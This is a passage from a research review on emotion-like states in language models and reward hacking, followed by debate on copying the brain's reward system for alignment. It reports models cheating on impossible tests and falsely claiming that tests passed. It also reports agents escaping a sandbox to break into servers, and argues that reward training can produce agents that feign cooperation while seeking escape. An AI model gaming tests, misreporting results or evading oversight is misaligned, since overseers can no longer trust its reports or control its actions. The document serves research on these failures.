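An alarm with a fixed threshold would work badly because in 73 percent of the honest runs, the reading at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. The rise within a run was more informative, separating honest runs from cheating ones with an AUROC of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. That could justify a closer look at a run, but it isn't accurate enough to prove cheating.

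Task badness is also not simply the reverse of the value axis. When the researchers rebuilt the value axis in the same Qwen model, its cosine with task badness was 0.00, and neither direction performed better than chance on the other's task.

### Less cheating, then blindness to failure

The researchers next subtracted task badness as Qwen worked on one impossible task, on which it cheated in 97 percent of runs without steering. They tried other directions at the same strength, a push one-quarter as large as the activations themselves:

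| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| A random direction | About 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| The task being impossible | 80% |
| Hard work that is making progress | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

Nostalgia has no obvious connection with failed tests, so part of the reduction may come from disturbing the model along almost any emotional direction. Task badness still produced a much larger reduction than nostalgia did. On a second task, where Qwen cheated in 41 percent of runs, adding task badness raised the rate to 87 percent and adding desperation raised it to 83 percent.

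At this strength the model still understood its situation. It pointed out the contradiction in 99 percent of its replies to a rejected submission, and its scores on general tests changed by less than two points, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. Steering may only have delayed some of the cheating, because the runs that still ended in cheating did so at a median of turn 62, compared with turn 45 without steering. The honest runs continued until they hit a limit on submissions, and a higher limit would show how many eventually cheat.

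Stronger steering did more harm than good:

| Strength of subtraction | Runs with cheating | Replies that pointed out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

The last column covers only runs without cheating. At a strength of 0.5, Qwen repeatedly reported that a test had passed in 13 of 20 runs, even immediately after a message that the test had failed. An evaluation that counted only cheating would have given this model a perfect score. Ordinary coding tests would also have missed the fault, because the model solved the possible version of the task in all 20 attempts, and claims of success are often correct when a task can be solved.

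The researchers split the direction in two to find out which part mattered. One part lay along 53 emotion directions and most resembled feeling desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated. The remainder had more to do with the task. With both parts scaled to the same strength, subtracting the emotional part cut cheating to 33 percent, while subtracting the remainder cut it to 70 percent. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reduce the pressure without affecting the model's knowledge of the task. But strong steering against desperation also disrupted Qwen's recognition of failure, so an emotional direction also contains some information about the task.

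The steering doses were also about ten times larger than the natural rise in task badness before a cheat. Steering at one layer may understate the state's effect across the whole model, but Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that these natural changes probably explain only part of the cheating.

### Weaker results in GPT-OSS and Gemma

The researchers gave GPT-OSS programming problems that have honest solutions, along with a forbidden function that returns the answer. Task badness was equally high in runs that ended in cheating and runs that failed honestly. Subtracting the task-badness direction reduced cheating from 18.7 to 4.0 percent, but one of two random directions reduced it further, to one case in 146 runs. That random direction also made the model write about three times as much and solve more problems honestly. Under the rule the researchers had set in advance, the effect of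 subtracting the task-badness direction was therefore not specific to task badness. Adding the task-badness direction didn't increase cheating.

The results for Gemma on ImpossibleBench were closer to Qwen's. Gemma's cheating rate rose from 42 to 56 percent when the researchers added task badness and fell to 20 percent when they subtracted the larger of two doses. A comparable random direction made no significant difference.

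On a second benchmark, steering Gemma had no clear effect. The model had to write a business document that a reviewer always rejected, and it could open a competitor's finished version. It cheated in 35 percent of runs without steering, 32 percent with task badness subtracted and 43 percent with it added. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The instructions didn't clearly forbid opening the file, and the researchers suggest that the state matters only when a model knowingly breaks a rule, but they proposed this after seeing the result. Running the same task with and without an explicit ban could test their explanation.

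### Contrary results in small models

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) extends the method to much smaller models, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. It found emotion directions in these models, and steering changed what they wrote at every size. It is less clear whether the directions control cheating in the same way.

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, an independent researcher's post, tested Gemma-2-2B. The model learned that it had failed seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again. In one version it could cheat by changing a setting that marks the solution as verified. In another it could copy an answer from a stored file. The researcher steered towards and away from a combination of calm and confidence, with 50 responses per condition:

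| Way to cheat | Away from calm and confidence | No steering | Towards calm and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the setting | 4% | 26% | 44% |
| Copy the stored answer | 0% | 46% | 8% |

On the first task, steering toward calm and confidence increased cheating, whereas calm reduced it in Claude. On the second task, steering in either direction reduced cheating. A designer who tuned the steering to reduce one kind of cheating could therefore increase another.

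The rise to 44 percent is uncertain. Two language models graded the responses for cheating, and their grades agreed only moderately, so the researcher trusts only differences of more than about 15 points. This one is 18. An earlier run with different prompts and directions gave 28 percent. Steering towards calm alone gave 22 percent, even though the directions for calm and confidence were nearly identical. The results are a reason to test each model and task separately, but they don't overturn the findings in larger models.

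Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, instead varied the wording of the request, giving Qwen 3.5 0.8B impossible coding tasks followed by one of eight messages, with 20 runs per message. Words associated with shortcuts appeared in 11 of the 20 runs after the "pressure" message, 3 after an urgent one, 2 after a threat and none after messages meant to shame or calm the model. But the "pressure" message said that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, so the model may have acted on that permission. In a test with only four prompts, steering towards pressure made a 2-billion-parameter version slightly more likely to choose a shortcut and the 0.8B version less likely.

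Permission matters in larger agents too. *CheatBench* (2026) found that telling agents to submit their own work, or not to cheat, often reduced cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it. In one case, Claude Opus 5 opened a colleague's designs immediately after writing that it should not read them.

Researchers can also reduce cheating without looking for emotion. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, built a direction from examples in which Qwen3.5-27B decided to cheat or declined to, and capped the reading along it. If the cap is 3 and the reading is 5, the program subtracts 2. If the reading is 2, it changes nothing. This significantly reduced reward hacking with little loss of ability, and directions from coding tasks also worked in other domains. Task badness needs no examples of cheating,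 so it could help with kinds of cheating nobody has seen yet. When a developer has examples, an emotional direction is worth using only if it works better than this more direct method.

### Does repeated failure lead to cheating?

In steering experiments, researchers impose a state on the model. Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether ordinary failure has a similar effect. They gave Gemma 3 27B up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then an opportunity to break a rule. After seven rejections, misbehaviour rose from 49 to 65 percent. Nearly all of the increase came from one kind of scenario, in which the model could read a forbidden answer key and misbehaviour rose by 38 percentage points. Conversation length alone can't explain the difference, because the neutral conversations were equally long.

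Internal readings of frustration and desperation, taken just before each opportunity to misbehave, helped predict misbehaviour. The odds of it rose by about 31 percent for each standard deviation increase in either reading. How frustrated the reply sounded did not predict misbehaviour, which fits Anthropic's finding that a desperate state can leave no trace in the text. But misbehaviour fell by 4 points when this model was steered towards desperation, as it did when the model was steered in a random direction. The steering doses were small, so this is only weak evidence against a causal role for desperation.

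Newer Claude models don't fit the pattern. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that the length of a losing streak predicted their cheating no better than chance (AUROC 0.517).

Long tasks could also lead to cheating without any emotional state, because they give a model more time to find a weakness as well as more chances to fail. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, remembered the earlier games and could cheat through a hidden route to the solution. Those that cheated often needed several games, some of which they won, to discover how, and then almost always cheated again.

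*SpecBench* (2026) found that reward hacking increased with the size of the program an agent had to write. It attributes this mainly to the number of parts that must work together, and less to the difficulty of any one part. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) attributes the pressure to the agent's situation. As a task goes on, following the rules may take more time or resources, or become impossible, and an agent that weighed only these drawbacks would break the rules more often.

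These explanations can all be true. A difficult situation may produce an internal state, which may then make cheating more likely. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could change only the internal state, as steering does. They could also change how the failures are described while keeping the remaining options and their downsides the same.

In 2026, AI agents working on a very difficult cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into servers at the company Hugging Face. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that pressure-driven misbehaviour is most likely in cases like this, late in a long task that an agent keeps failing. Meek and colleagues blame badly configured training environments that the agents had learned to exploit. The first explanation would lead a developer to watch agents more closely after repeated failures, and the second to fix the training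 environments. Without measurements of those agents' internal states, we can't tell how much pressure contributed.

### Functional welfare as a safety variable

Jhaveri and colleagues argue that safety researchers should study emotion-like states whether or not AI systems have moral status. They define functional welfare as the welfare-like behaviour and dispositions that vary with a model's representation of how well it is doing relative to its goals. They consider the usual explanations of bad behaviour incomplete, namely that a model is exploiting a poor measure of success or pursuing its own goals. They say that steering a model towards desperation greatly increases blackmail without changing the model's goals or its understanding of the situation.

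That last step is doubtful. Strong steering made Qwen misread test results, so steering can change a model's understanding of its situation. Weaker steering may do so less visibly. The argument needs evidence that a desperate model judges the facts as accurately as a calm one and then acts differently. Qwen still recognized that the tests were contradictory under moderate steering, which provides some of this evidence.

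Their practical proposals don't depend on that step. Safety tests usually begin with a fresh conversation, so they may miss how a model behaves after an hour of failure. Jhaveri and colleagues want tests that include a history of successes and setbacks, monitors that track these states during use, and training that keeps them within a harmless range. They oppose making models as cheerful as possible, because a model in a very positive state may become flattering or too compliant.

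Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that anyone can measure AI welfare. Developers shape both the model and the signs by which they judge it, so they can train it to express more or less distress, and can choose the measure that gives the answer they prefer. A person can lie on a questionnaire but can't also change their stress hormones and brain scans to match. Training could alter every sign in a model at once, so agreement among the signs proves little. Nothing outside the measurements reveals an error either, since a mistaken welfare score need not have any visible consequence, whereas a failed safety measure may harm someone.

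Jhaveri and colleagues reply that functional welfare only has to explain and predict behaviour. They propose three tests: different indicators should move together, the state should predict behaviour in settings unlike the one that produced it, and a model trained to have a different state should behave differently even when it continues the same conversation. Gemma passed the first two only in part. After rejection, every indicator moved towards distress, but the situation that looked worst depended on the indicator, and rejection had no effect on a separate arithmetic task.

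The reply works for reward hacking because researchers can observe cheating without a welfare score. A measurement that helps predict cheating is useful even if "welfare" is a poor name for it. The reply doesn't resolve the broader objection, because predicting cheating can't establish whether a model is well or badly off.

### Less pressure without less awareness

The steering experiments suggest that a model should detect failure accurately but be less driven to cheat in response. Developers have tested parts of this idea in training, mostly on Gemma 3.

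In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) found that training a model as an assistant can increase the distress it expresses. Before assistant training, models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families expressed similar amounts of distress. The training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. The researchers then trained Gemma to prefer calm replies to frustrated ones, using only 280 pairs of replies. The share of replies showing high frustration fell from 35 to 0.3 percent, and internal signs of negative emotion also fell, with no drop in maths and reasoning scores. Reassuring the model in the prompt had worked less well. The study did not measure reward hacking.

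Jhaveri and colleagues measured both rule-breaking and the ability to correct mistakes. They trained copies of Gemma in five ways and had each continue the same conversations, in which the original model had already suffered seven rejections. The table gives changes from the original model in percentage points:

| Training material | Misbehaviour after rejection | Extra misbehaviour due to rejection | Repair of planted errors |
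|---|---|---|---|
| Calm worked solutions, plus practice finding errors | −18.5 | −3.8 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral worked solutions, plus practice finding errors | −16.3 | +2.0 | About the same |
| Calm worked solutions only | −11.7 | +2.6 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| A joyful character | −29.2 | −12.5 | −5.2 |
| Documents presenting failure in a better light | −39.1 | −18.7 | −22.7 |

Practice in finding errors preserved the model's ability to correct them, and a calm tone made little difference to its frustration. But with all three kinds of worked solutions, the model misbehaved less after neutral conversations as well, and any change in how much extra misbehaviour rejection caused was too small to distinguish from zero. Only the joyful character and the documents clearly weakened the link between failure and rule-breaking, and both made the model worse at correcting errors.

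The same trade-off appeared in Qwen under strong steering. So far, training has reduced rule-breaking while preserving a model's ability to notice mistakes, but it has not clearly removed the effect of repeated failure without damaging that ability. The researchers ran the joyful-character training and the document training only once each, so those two results could differ in a repeat.

Developers should be especially careful about using the internal reading as a reward. In Qwen, task badness ended at 0.8 percent in cheating runs and 5.6 percent in honest failures, so a reward for low task badness would favour cheating over honest failure. Anthropic also warns that training a model to suppress emotional expression could teach it to conceal the underlying state. It suggests monitoring these readings, training models not to associate failed tests with desperation, and including examples of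 resilience in pretraining text. The study tested none of these suggestions in training.

Ordinary rewards could also strengthen the link between failure and cheating. Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 attempts at a task that nobody realizes is impossible. In 19 attempts the model fails honestly and scores 0, and in one it cheats and scores 1. Many training methods compare each attempt with the group's average, here 0.05. They would reinforce the cheating attempt for scoring 0.95 above average and discourage each honest attempt for scoring 0.05 below it, even one where the model correctly reported that the tests contradict each other. If most cheating follows a long series of failures, training may teach the model to cheat in that state.

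Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that exploitation of flawed tasks rose by 32 to 170 percent. This is consistent with the possibility, but the study didn't measure emotional states, and models could learn to exploit flaws without them.

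They also found that letting a model withdraw from a task reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A developer could go further during training by including tasks known to be impossible and rewarding the model for correctly reporting the contradiction. Reporting a contradiction on a solvable task should earn no reward, or the model may learn to give up whenever the work is hard.

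## Arguments for and against copying the brain's reward system

Training a finished model to stay calm changes how it reacts to failure. Some researchers would rather start with the reward a model learns from. They study the brain because people learn from rewards such as food, comfort and company, and most come to care about others at least some of the time.

The brain is good evidence that some combination of rewards and experience can produce honesty and kindness, since people learn from reward and can end up with both. It is weaker evidence about which parts of that combination are responsible, because a childhood also supplies a body, parents, a language and companions of roughly equal power. It is weakest as evidence about how a machine with a copied reward system would behave if it thought faster than people and could duplicate itself. Sutskever's argument from one patient made a similar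 leap from brain to machine.

### The learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts with almost no knowledge and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that genes specify. It produces reflexes and supplies the rewards that train the rest of the brain.

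Byrnes complains that scientists who connect neuroscience with AI mostly study how a reward changes the learner, and that hardly anyone studies what the reward function contains. Its contents matter a great deal. If a programmer reverses the sign of the reward in a program that learns board games, the same code learns to lose as skilfully as it would have learned to win. Byrnes wants AI researchers to build a field around this question, and he proposes some concepts for it in *Reward Function Design* (2025), though he admits that he doesn't have all the answers.

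An essay in the magazine Asterisk calls this the "sweet lesson" of neuroscience, in response to the "bitter lesson" of computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued in 2019 that simple methods with huge amounts of data and computing power beat hand-crafted designs. The essay grants that AI has largely mastered network architectures and learning rules without much help from the brain, but argues that training signals are still underexplored. It argues that evolution filled the brain with specialized training signals because survival and reproduction come too late in life for a young animal to learn from them.

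Some evidence supports the division. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if the detailed inherited instructions were there. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which might need many cell types anyway. Songbirds provide a more direct example. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song, and as it practises, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The bird's reward therefore depends on a comparison inside its own brain and on why it is singing.

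### Rewards that depend on thoughts

A fixed circuit in the brainstem can detect something that looks like a spider, but not the knowledge that a spider is somewhere under the bed. That knowledge exists only as a pattern in the cortex, and genes can't specify in advance where the pattern will form. This is a case of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how abstract symbols connect to things in the world. The knowledge has to be unpleasant too, because if the sight of a spider were the only unpleasant part, people could feel better by closing their eyes.

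Byrnes proposes that the brain solves the problem with learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one receives activity from the cortex and learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as a racing heart. After a few encounters with spiders, the predictor also responds to a cobweb or a warning from a friend, and its output can set off the reaction. Byrnes suggests that such a predictor learns only while the person pays attention to what is in front of them, so imagining a spider doesn't retrain it.

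In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) he uses the same parts to explain compassion. One predictor has learned, from a person's own experience, which thoughts go with pleasure and displeasure. When the person notices somebody else, their attention briefly leaves their own body, and the predictor responds to the feeling they attribute to the other person. In simplified form, the resulting reward is

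reward = friendship × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure

The friendship value is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Suppose a colleague seems upset, with an apparent pleasure of −3, and the encounter has an importance of 2. If the colleague is a friend (+1), the observer's reward is −6, and the observer is motivated to help. If the colleague is an enemy (−1), the reward is +6, and the observer enjoys seeing the colleague upset. Byrnes argues that the same circuit makes people want to be liked, because it responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact with them, which is also when that person is thinking about them.

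A reward of this kind can work at any distance. Byrnes imagines a supernatural being offering to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he destroys a planet of happy aliens, too far away for anyone to find out. He would refuse, because the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant.

He is much more confident in the learned predictors than in the compassion circuit, which he calls speculative and oversimplified at best. The latest preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still has "a sketch" in its title.

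### Rewards that depend only on results

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on what an outsider could observe, namely the agent's actions and the state of the world. Nearly all rewards in AI fit this description, including points for winning a game and ratings of a chatbot's answers. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that such rewards in practice punish lies only when they are caught, and so will eventually produce agents that pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control.

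As with tampering, a penalty deters lying only if the chance of detection is high enough. An agent that can't judge that chance may learn to be honest in every case, but one that can will learn to lie only when it is unlikely to be caught.

Developers could set traps in which the agent seems to be unobserved but isn't. Byrnes doubts that punishing an agent for falling into them would change what it wants. He compares the agent to a prisoner whom guards have caught escaping several times. If a riot left the gate open and a bus waiting outside, the prisoner would leave, because punishment taught him which attempts fail rather than to dislike escaping. Byrnes also doubts that an agent would prefer honesty for being the simpler rule, since game-playing programs already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding Pac-Man's ghosts except when they turn blue.

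Byrnes concedes that training doesn't always find the strategy with the highest reward, so his argument isn't conclusive. It also leaves open whether rewarding an agent's thoughts would be any safer. Curiosity rewards depend on what an agent knows as well as what it does, and Byrnes thinks they make the problem harder. He has not yet explained exactly how human social rewards avoid the failure he predicts for other rewards.

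### A locked cost and a map of feelings

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a similar plan as an engineering design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). One module, the intrinsic cost, calculates the agent's present discomfort, such as from a low battery. A second, trainable module predicts future discomfort, much like a value function, and the agent plans actions that keep the total low. LeCun suggests that designers could also build in drives such as a preference for seeing people happy. The intrinsic cost must stay fixed during learning to prevent the agent's behaviour from drifting.

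Locking an agent's objective prevents the agent from editing it but not from satisfying it in unintended ways. The boat that circled in the lagoon, for example, never changed how its score was calculated. LeCun's fixed module takes its input from parts of the system that learn, so it too faces the symbol grounding problem. A designer would have to find the pattern in those parts that represents "this person is happy" and make sure it keeps that meaning as the agent learns.

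In *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) argue that an AI can't infer the values of the people it serves from their behaviour alone, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. For example, a person may attribute a pounding heart to romantic attraction or to exercise, and value the moment differently in each case. They therefore want AI systems to model how people's feelings form, including the bodily signals behind them. They call this approach affectivist because it treats feeling as the core of all human evaluation.

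They begin with the worm *C. elegans*, which finds food by moving up a chemical gradient. Some of its sensory neurons appear to report relative change:

signal = rate of change of log(concentration)

A rise from 10 units to 11 produces the same signal as a rise from 100 to 110. Sennesh and Ramstead suggest that valence began as a signal like this and later evolved to help animals navigate among states of their own bodies too. Like a homeostatic reward, this kind of signal gives an animal no reason to pile up food without limit. If the surroundings stay the same, a worm that returns to its starting point has gained nothing overall, just as an agent can't accumulate potential-based reward by going in circles.

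The researchers chose the worm partly because it can't learn that one event predicts a later one, which makes its present preferences easier to infer. Those preferences are much simpler than a person's decision about whether to keep a promise, and the researchers acknowledge that a human model would need many more dimensions. Even a perfect model of human feeling wouldn't make an AI kind, because a swindler also benefits from knowing what people feel. The proposal could help an AI identify what people want, but its designers would still have to make it care about those wants. The forum post *Emotions = Reward Functions* suggests writing each human emotion as a reward and comparing how agents behave with different combinations, but it reports no tests.

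### Evolution as a designer of rewards

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it had hundreds of millions of years to adjust animals' rewards accordingly. Once people had contraception, those rewards stopped tracking reproduction within a few generations. Cheap sugar had a similar effect on appetite. If such a long search, tested on real animals, produced rewards that failed when technology changed, a programmer's first attempt will probably fail too. An advanced AI might itself invent the technology that makes its reward stop working.

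Engineers can at least revise a reward much faster than evolution can, provided the agent doesn't stop them. A better reply is that nobody wants an AI to maximize its descendants. People who use contraception still love their children, and some people adopt children who carry none of their genes. Judged by genetic fitness, adoption is a malfunction of parental feeling, but it is close to what a designer would hope for. A designer who wants to reproduce human kindness needs rewards that still produce it in modern conditions, and the brain's rewards do so to a fair extent.

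The lesson also depends on whether one compares AI training to evolution or to learning within a single lifetime. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet many people don't care about doing so. Within a lifetime, the reward is pleasure and pain, and people do mostly want what has rewarded them. *Foom & Doom 2* lists the evolution analogy as one reason Byrnes is less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI.

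Even within a lifetime, what people want only loosely matches what their brains reward. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug that would be highly rewarding to them. In Byrnes's terms, their value function gives a low score to something their reward function would score highly, and they act on the value function. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids and so changes their own reward. We admire this in a person, but a programmer might be alarmed if an AI altered its reward to protect the values it already had.

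### Missing maps and unwanted instincts

To copy the brain's rewards, researchers first have to find them. Byrnes can only guess where the neurons that distinguish friends from enemies might be. He thinks a complete account of human emotions might require a full wiring diagram of a human brain and a huge effort to interpret it, and he doesn't know how to get one soon. The *Asterisk* essay likewise predicts that very large brain-mapping projects will take more than a few years to produce results.

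Byrnes replies that designers need to copy the principle, not every neuron. Software can already recognize faces and voices, for example, so nobody has to copy how the brainstem does it. But the principle doesn't specify how strong each reward or penalty should be. In the grid world with food and water, a penalty for thirst helped only within a narrow range, and getting the strength of a sympathy reward wrong could be far more dangerous.

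Some human instincts should also be left out of an AI's reward system. People can enjoy hurting an enemy, as feuds, bullying and torture show. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes proposes making the friendship term always positive, which removes the reward for an enemy's pain. An AI could still oppose a bully out of concern for the victim. But in his theory, people recognize a feeling in others partly through their own experience of it, so an AI that had never felt spite might be bad at noticing it.

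The kind instincts also cause problems. An agent driven purely by sympathy might put everyone on a heroin drip, since that would produce the most pleasure. Byrnes hopes that a reward for approval would restrain this by making the agent proud to respect people's wishes. But approval can also teach flattery, because it rewards the agent for seeming honest, whether or not it is. He suggests that honesty could instead grow out of an innate dislike of confusion and enjoyment of understanding things. An agent with these drives might come to admire others who share them, and then take pride in telling the truth. Byrnes thinks his own honesty developed this way, but admits that nobody trying to build an honest machine from scratch would come up with such a convoluted plan.

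### Reward as a cause and not a goal

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) challenges the assumption, shared by both sides of this debate, that an agent trained with reward must want it. Turner argues that training uses reward to strengthen some habits of thought and weaken others, and that the agent needn't even know about the reward. Suppose a supervisor presses a button to reward a robot whenever it picks up litter. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to pick up litter. If the robot never presses the button itself during training, nothing reinforces a desire to press it.

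Copying the brain's reward system is less attractive because the same reward could produce different values after a different upbringing. For example, some people turn down addictive drugs. But the argument is also somewhat reassuring, since an agent trained on a flawed reward won't necessarily devote itself to exploiting the flaw.

Byrnes can accept much of this, because his warning doesn't require an agent to want reward. An agent that only wanted to write an excellent scientific paper could still benefit from a secret copy of itself with more computers and money. He also expects long training to bring an agent's values closer to the reward, including the reward's errors. And an agent that plans ahead may learn how its training works and choose actions for the reward they bring, even if nothing reinforced that aim at first. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs that current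 AI systems have motivations resembling reward-seeking.

Researchers could test whether a model pursues reward by training it on a task and then creating a situation in which the rewarded action differs from the intended one. If the model takes the rewarded action only after learning how the reward works, it is probably pursuing the reward. If this information doesn't change what it does, it has more likely acquired a habit or some other goal.

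### Whether future systems will learn mainly from reward

Language models provide the strongest practical objection to copying the brain. They learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, and they pick up much of human conduct in the process. Developers then add written principles, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI method from 2022, where a model compares answers against a list of principles and developers base a reward on its judgements. The system still has a reward, but the reward uses concepts the model has already learned, so nobody has to build a detector for kindness by hand.

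Byrnes largely agrees about current systems. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), he estimates that even if reinforcement learning used half the computing power in training, it might supply only 0.01 percent of the information. He gives a made-up example in which imitation raises the chance of completing a task from almost nothing to 0.1 percent, and reinforcement then raises it to 90 percent. The second step makes the model useful but requires only about ten doublings of that chance, compared with more than 300 for the first. He also notes that models' written reasoning is still mostly readable, whereas heavy training on results alone should let it drift from ordinary language.

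Counting information may be a poor way to judge influence on character. One commenter objected that a model's goals could take very little information to specify and still matter more than all the facts it knows. Byrnes called this a reasonable position. He expects the good conduct that models learn from people to become diluted as developers use more reinforcement learning, and he thinks it is a bad sign that a comparatively small amount has already led to lying and cheating. The rise in exploitation that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured after reasoning training fits that concern. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* cites LeCun's comparison of training to a cake, with prediction as the bulk and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top, but notes that reinforcement learning may be taking a larger share of the computing power with agents.

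If AI models continue to get most of their abilities from learning to predict, the brain's reward system has little to offer AI developers, as the *Asterisk* essay concedes. Byrnes is preparing for "brain-like" AI, which he expects developers to build eventually. It would keep learning throughout its life and plan with its own model of the world. *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026) warns that such systems would tend to be ruthless, but excludes today's language models from the warning. Developers could usefully test saved copies of language models from different stages of training to see whether behavior gets steadily worse as they increase reinforcement learning and hold everything else constant.

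### Where human kindness comes from

Copying innate rewards makes sense only if they explain why people are kind. Children might instead absorb kindness from their culture, much as they absorb a language, with no special reward for another person's happiness.

Animal research shows that some social motives are innate. Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive mice to seek company. But wanting company isn't the same as wanting others to be well. Rats will free a trapped companion if they feel friendly towards it, which looks more like concern for its welfare. Byrnes warns that it may not be, because a freed rat might simply make a squeak that other rats find pleasant.

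People also vary widely in whom they care about. Some feel sorry for a fly and others don't, and someone who has always ignored bees may start to worry about them after reading an essay. These differences look cultural. Byrnes replies that culture affects which beings trigger the innate response. He may be right, but if his theory uses the same circuit to explain both concern and indifference, it needs some predictions that could more easily turn out false.

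His account of eye contact, for example, predicts that people who react strongly to someone looking at them, but weakly to a stranger's voice across the room, will care more about being liked than about how others feel. Researchers could measure those reactions and compare them with behaviour. They could also compare related species with different social behaviour, or trace where the brain's face detectors send their signals and test what each target does.

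Language models can behave kindly without a hypothalamus, so a machine doesn't need the brain's rewards to act well in ordinary circumstances. This doesn't count against Byrnes's theory of people, because the models learned from writers who had those rewards. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes considers the optimist's objection that almost no human or language model is a ruthless sociopath. He answers that neither is much like the agents he worries about, which would learn from reward without human social instincts or a foundation of imitation.

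### Kindness without enforcement

Human kindness developed among people who could punish one another. Byrnes considers whether it would last in an AI that nobody could punish. He notices that when he is tempted to lie, he often imagines being caught. A vastly more capable AI might know that nobody could catch it, so imagining this would not deter it. On the other hand, people also try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, though neither will expose their lies to other people. Byrnes concludes that some forms of pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions.

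History provides limited evidence about how power changes people. Many rulers became crueller as their power grew, although Byrnes cites Lee Kuan Yew, who dominated Singapore's politics for decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. These cases don't isolate the effect of power on an ordinary person, because even dictators depend on other people and ruthless people are more likely to win power.

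An agent could also find ways around a reward that depends on its thoughts. Suppose it loses 6 points for believing that someone is suffering and 4 points for the effort of helping, which ends the suffering and avoids the larger loss. Once it knows about the suffering, it should help, but it would lose no points if it never found out. People get around their own sympathy in similar ways when they avoid the news or decide that the victims don't really count. A bonus for learning how people are doing could offset this incentive, but the agent could exploit the bonus too.

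Designers face a dilemma over whether to keep updating the reward. If they keep training the predictors that recognize suffering or honesty, the agent will eventually reach situations where the labels are wrong and learn to exploit them. If they freeze the predictors, the agent's ideas will change until the old patterns no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept but leans towards continued updating, partly because human societies already work that way. He has also withdrawn an earlier suggestion that pausing the updates keeps people from becoming ruthless, and now thinks that pausing by itself produces things like phobias. The key feature of the alien example is that the reward depends on whether he believes the aliens are happy.

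A commenter on *Reward Function Design* suggested that an agent could treat its reward as evidence of what is valuable rather than as the valuable thing itself. It would then have reason to avoid irreversible actions, since later evidence might show that its reward had been wrong. This helps only while the agent remains unsure, because a confident agent with a bad reward would act as drastically as any other.

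Simulations could test part of the problem before anyone builds a powerful system. Experimenters could give agents a sympathy reward, then gradually increase how far ahead they plan and how much control they have over others. The simulated bird in the corridors needed its extra reward only while its planning was limited. Similarly, a sympathy reward might lead weak planners to help their neighbours, while stronger planners learn to look away or to make their neighbours appear happy. If the agents kept helping as their power grew, that would be better evidence than any human ruler can provide, but only about agents far simpler than the ones Byrnes has in mind.
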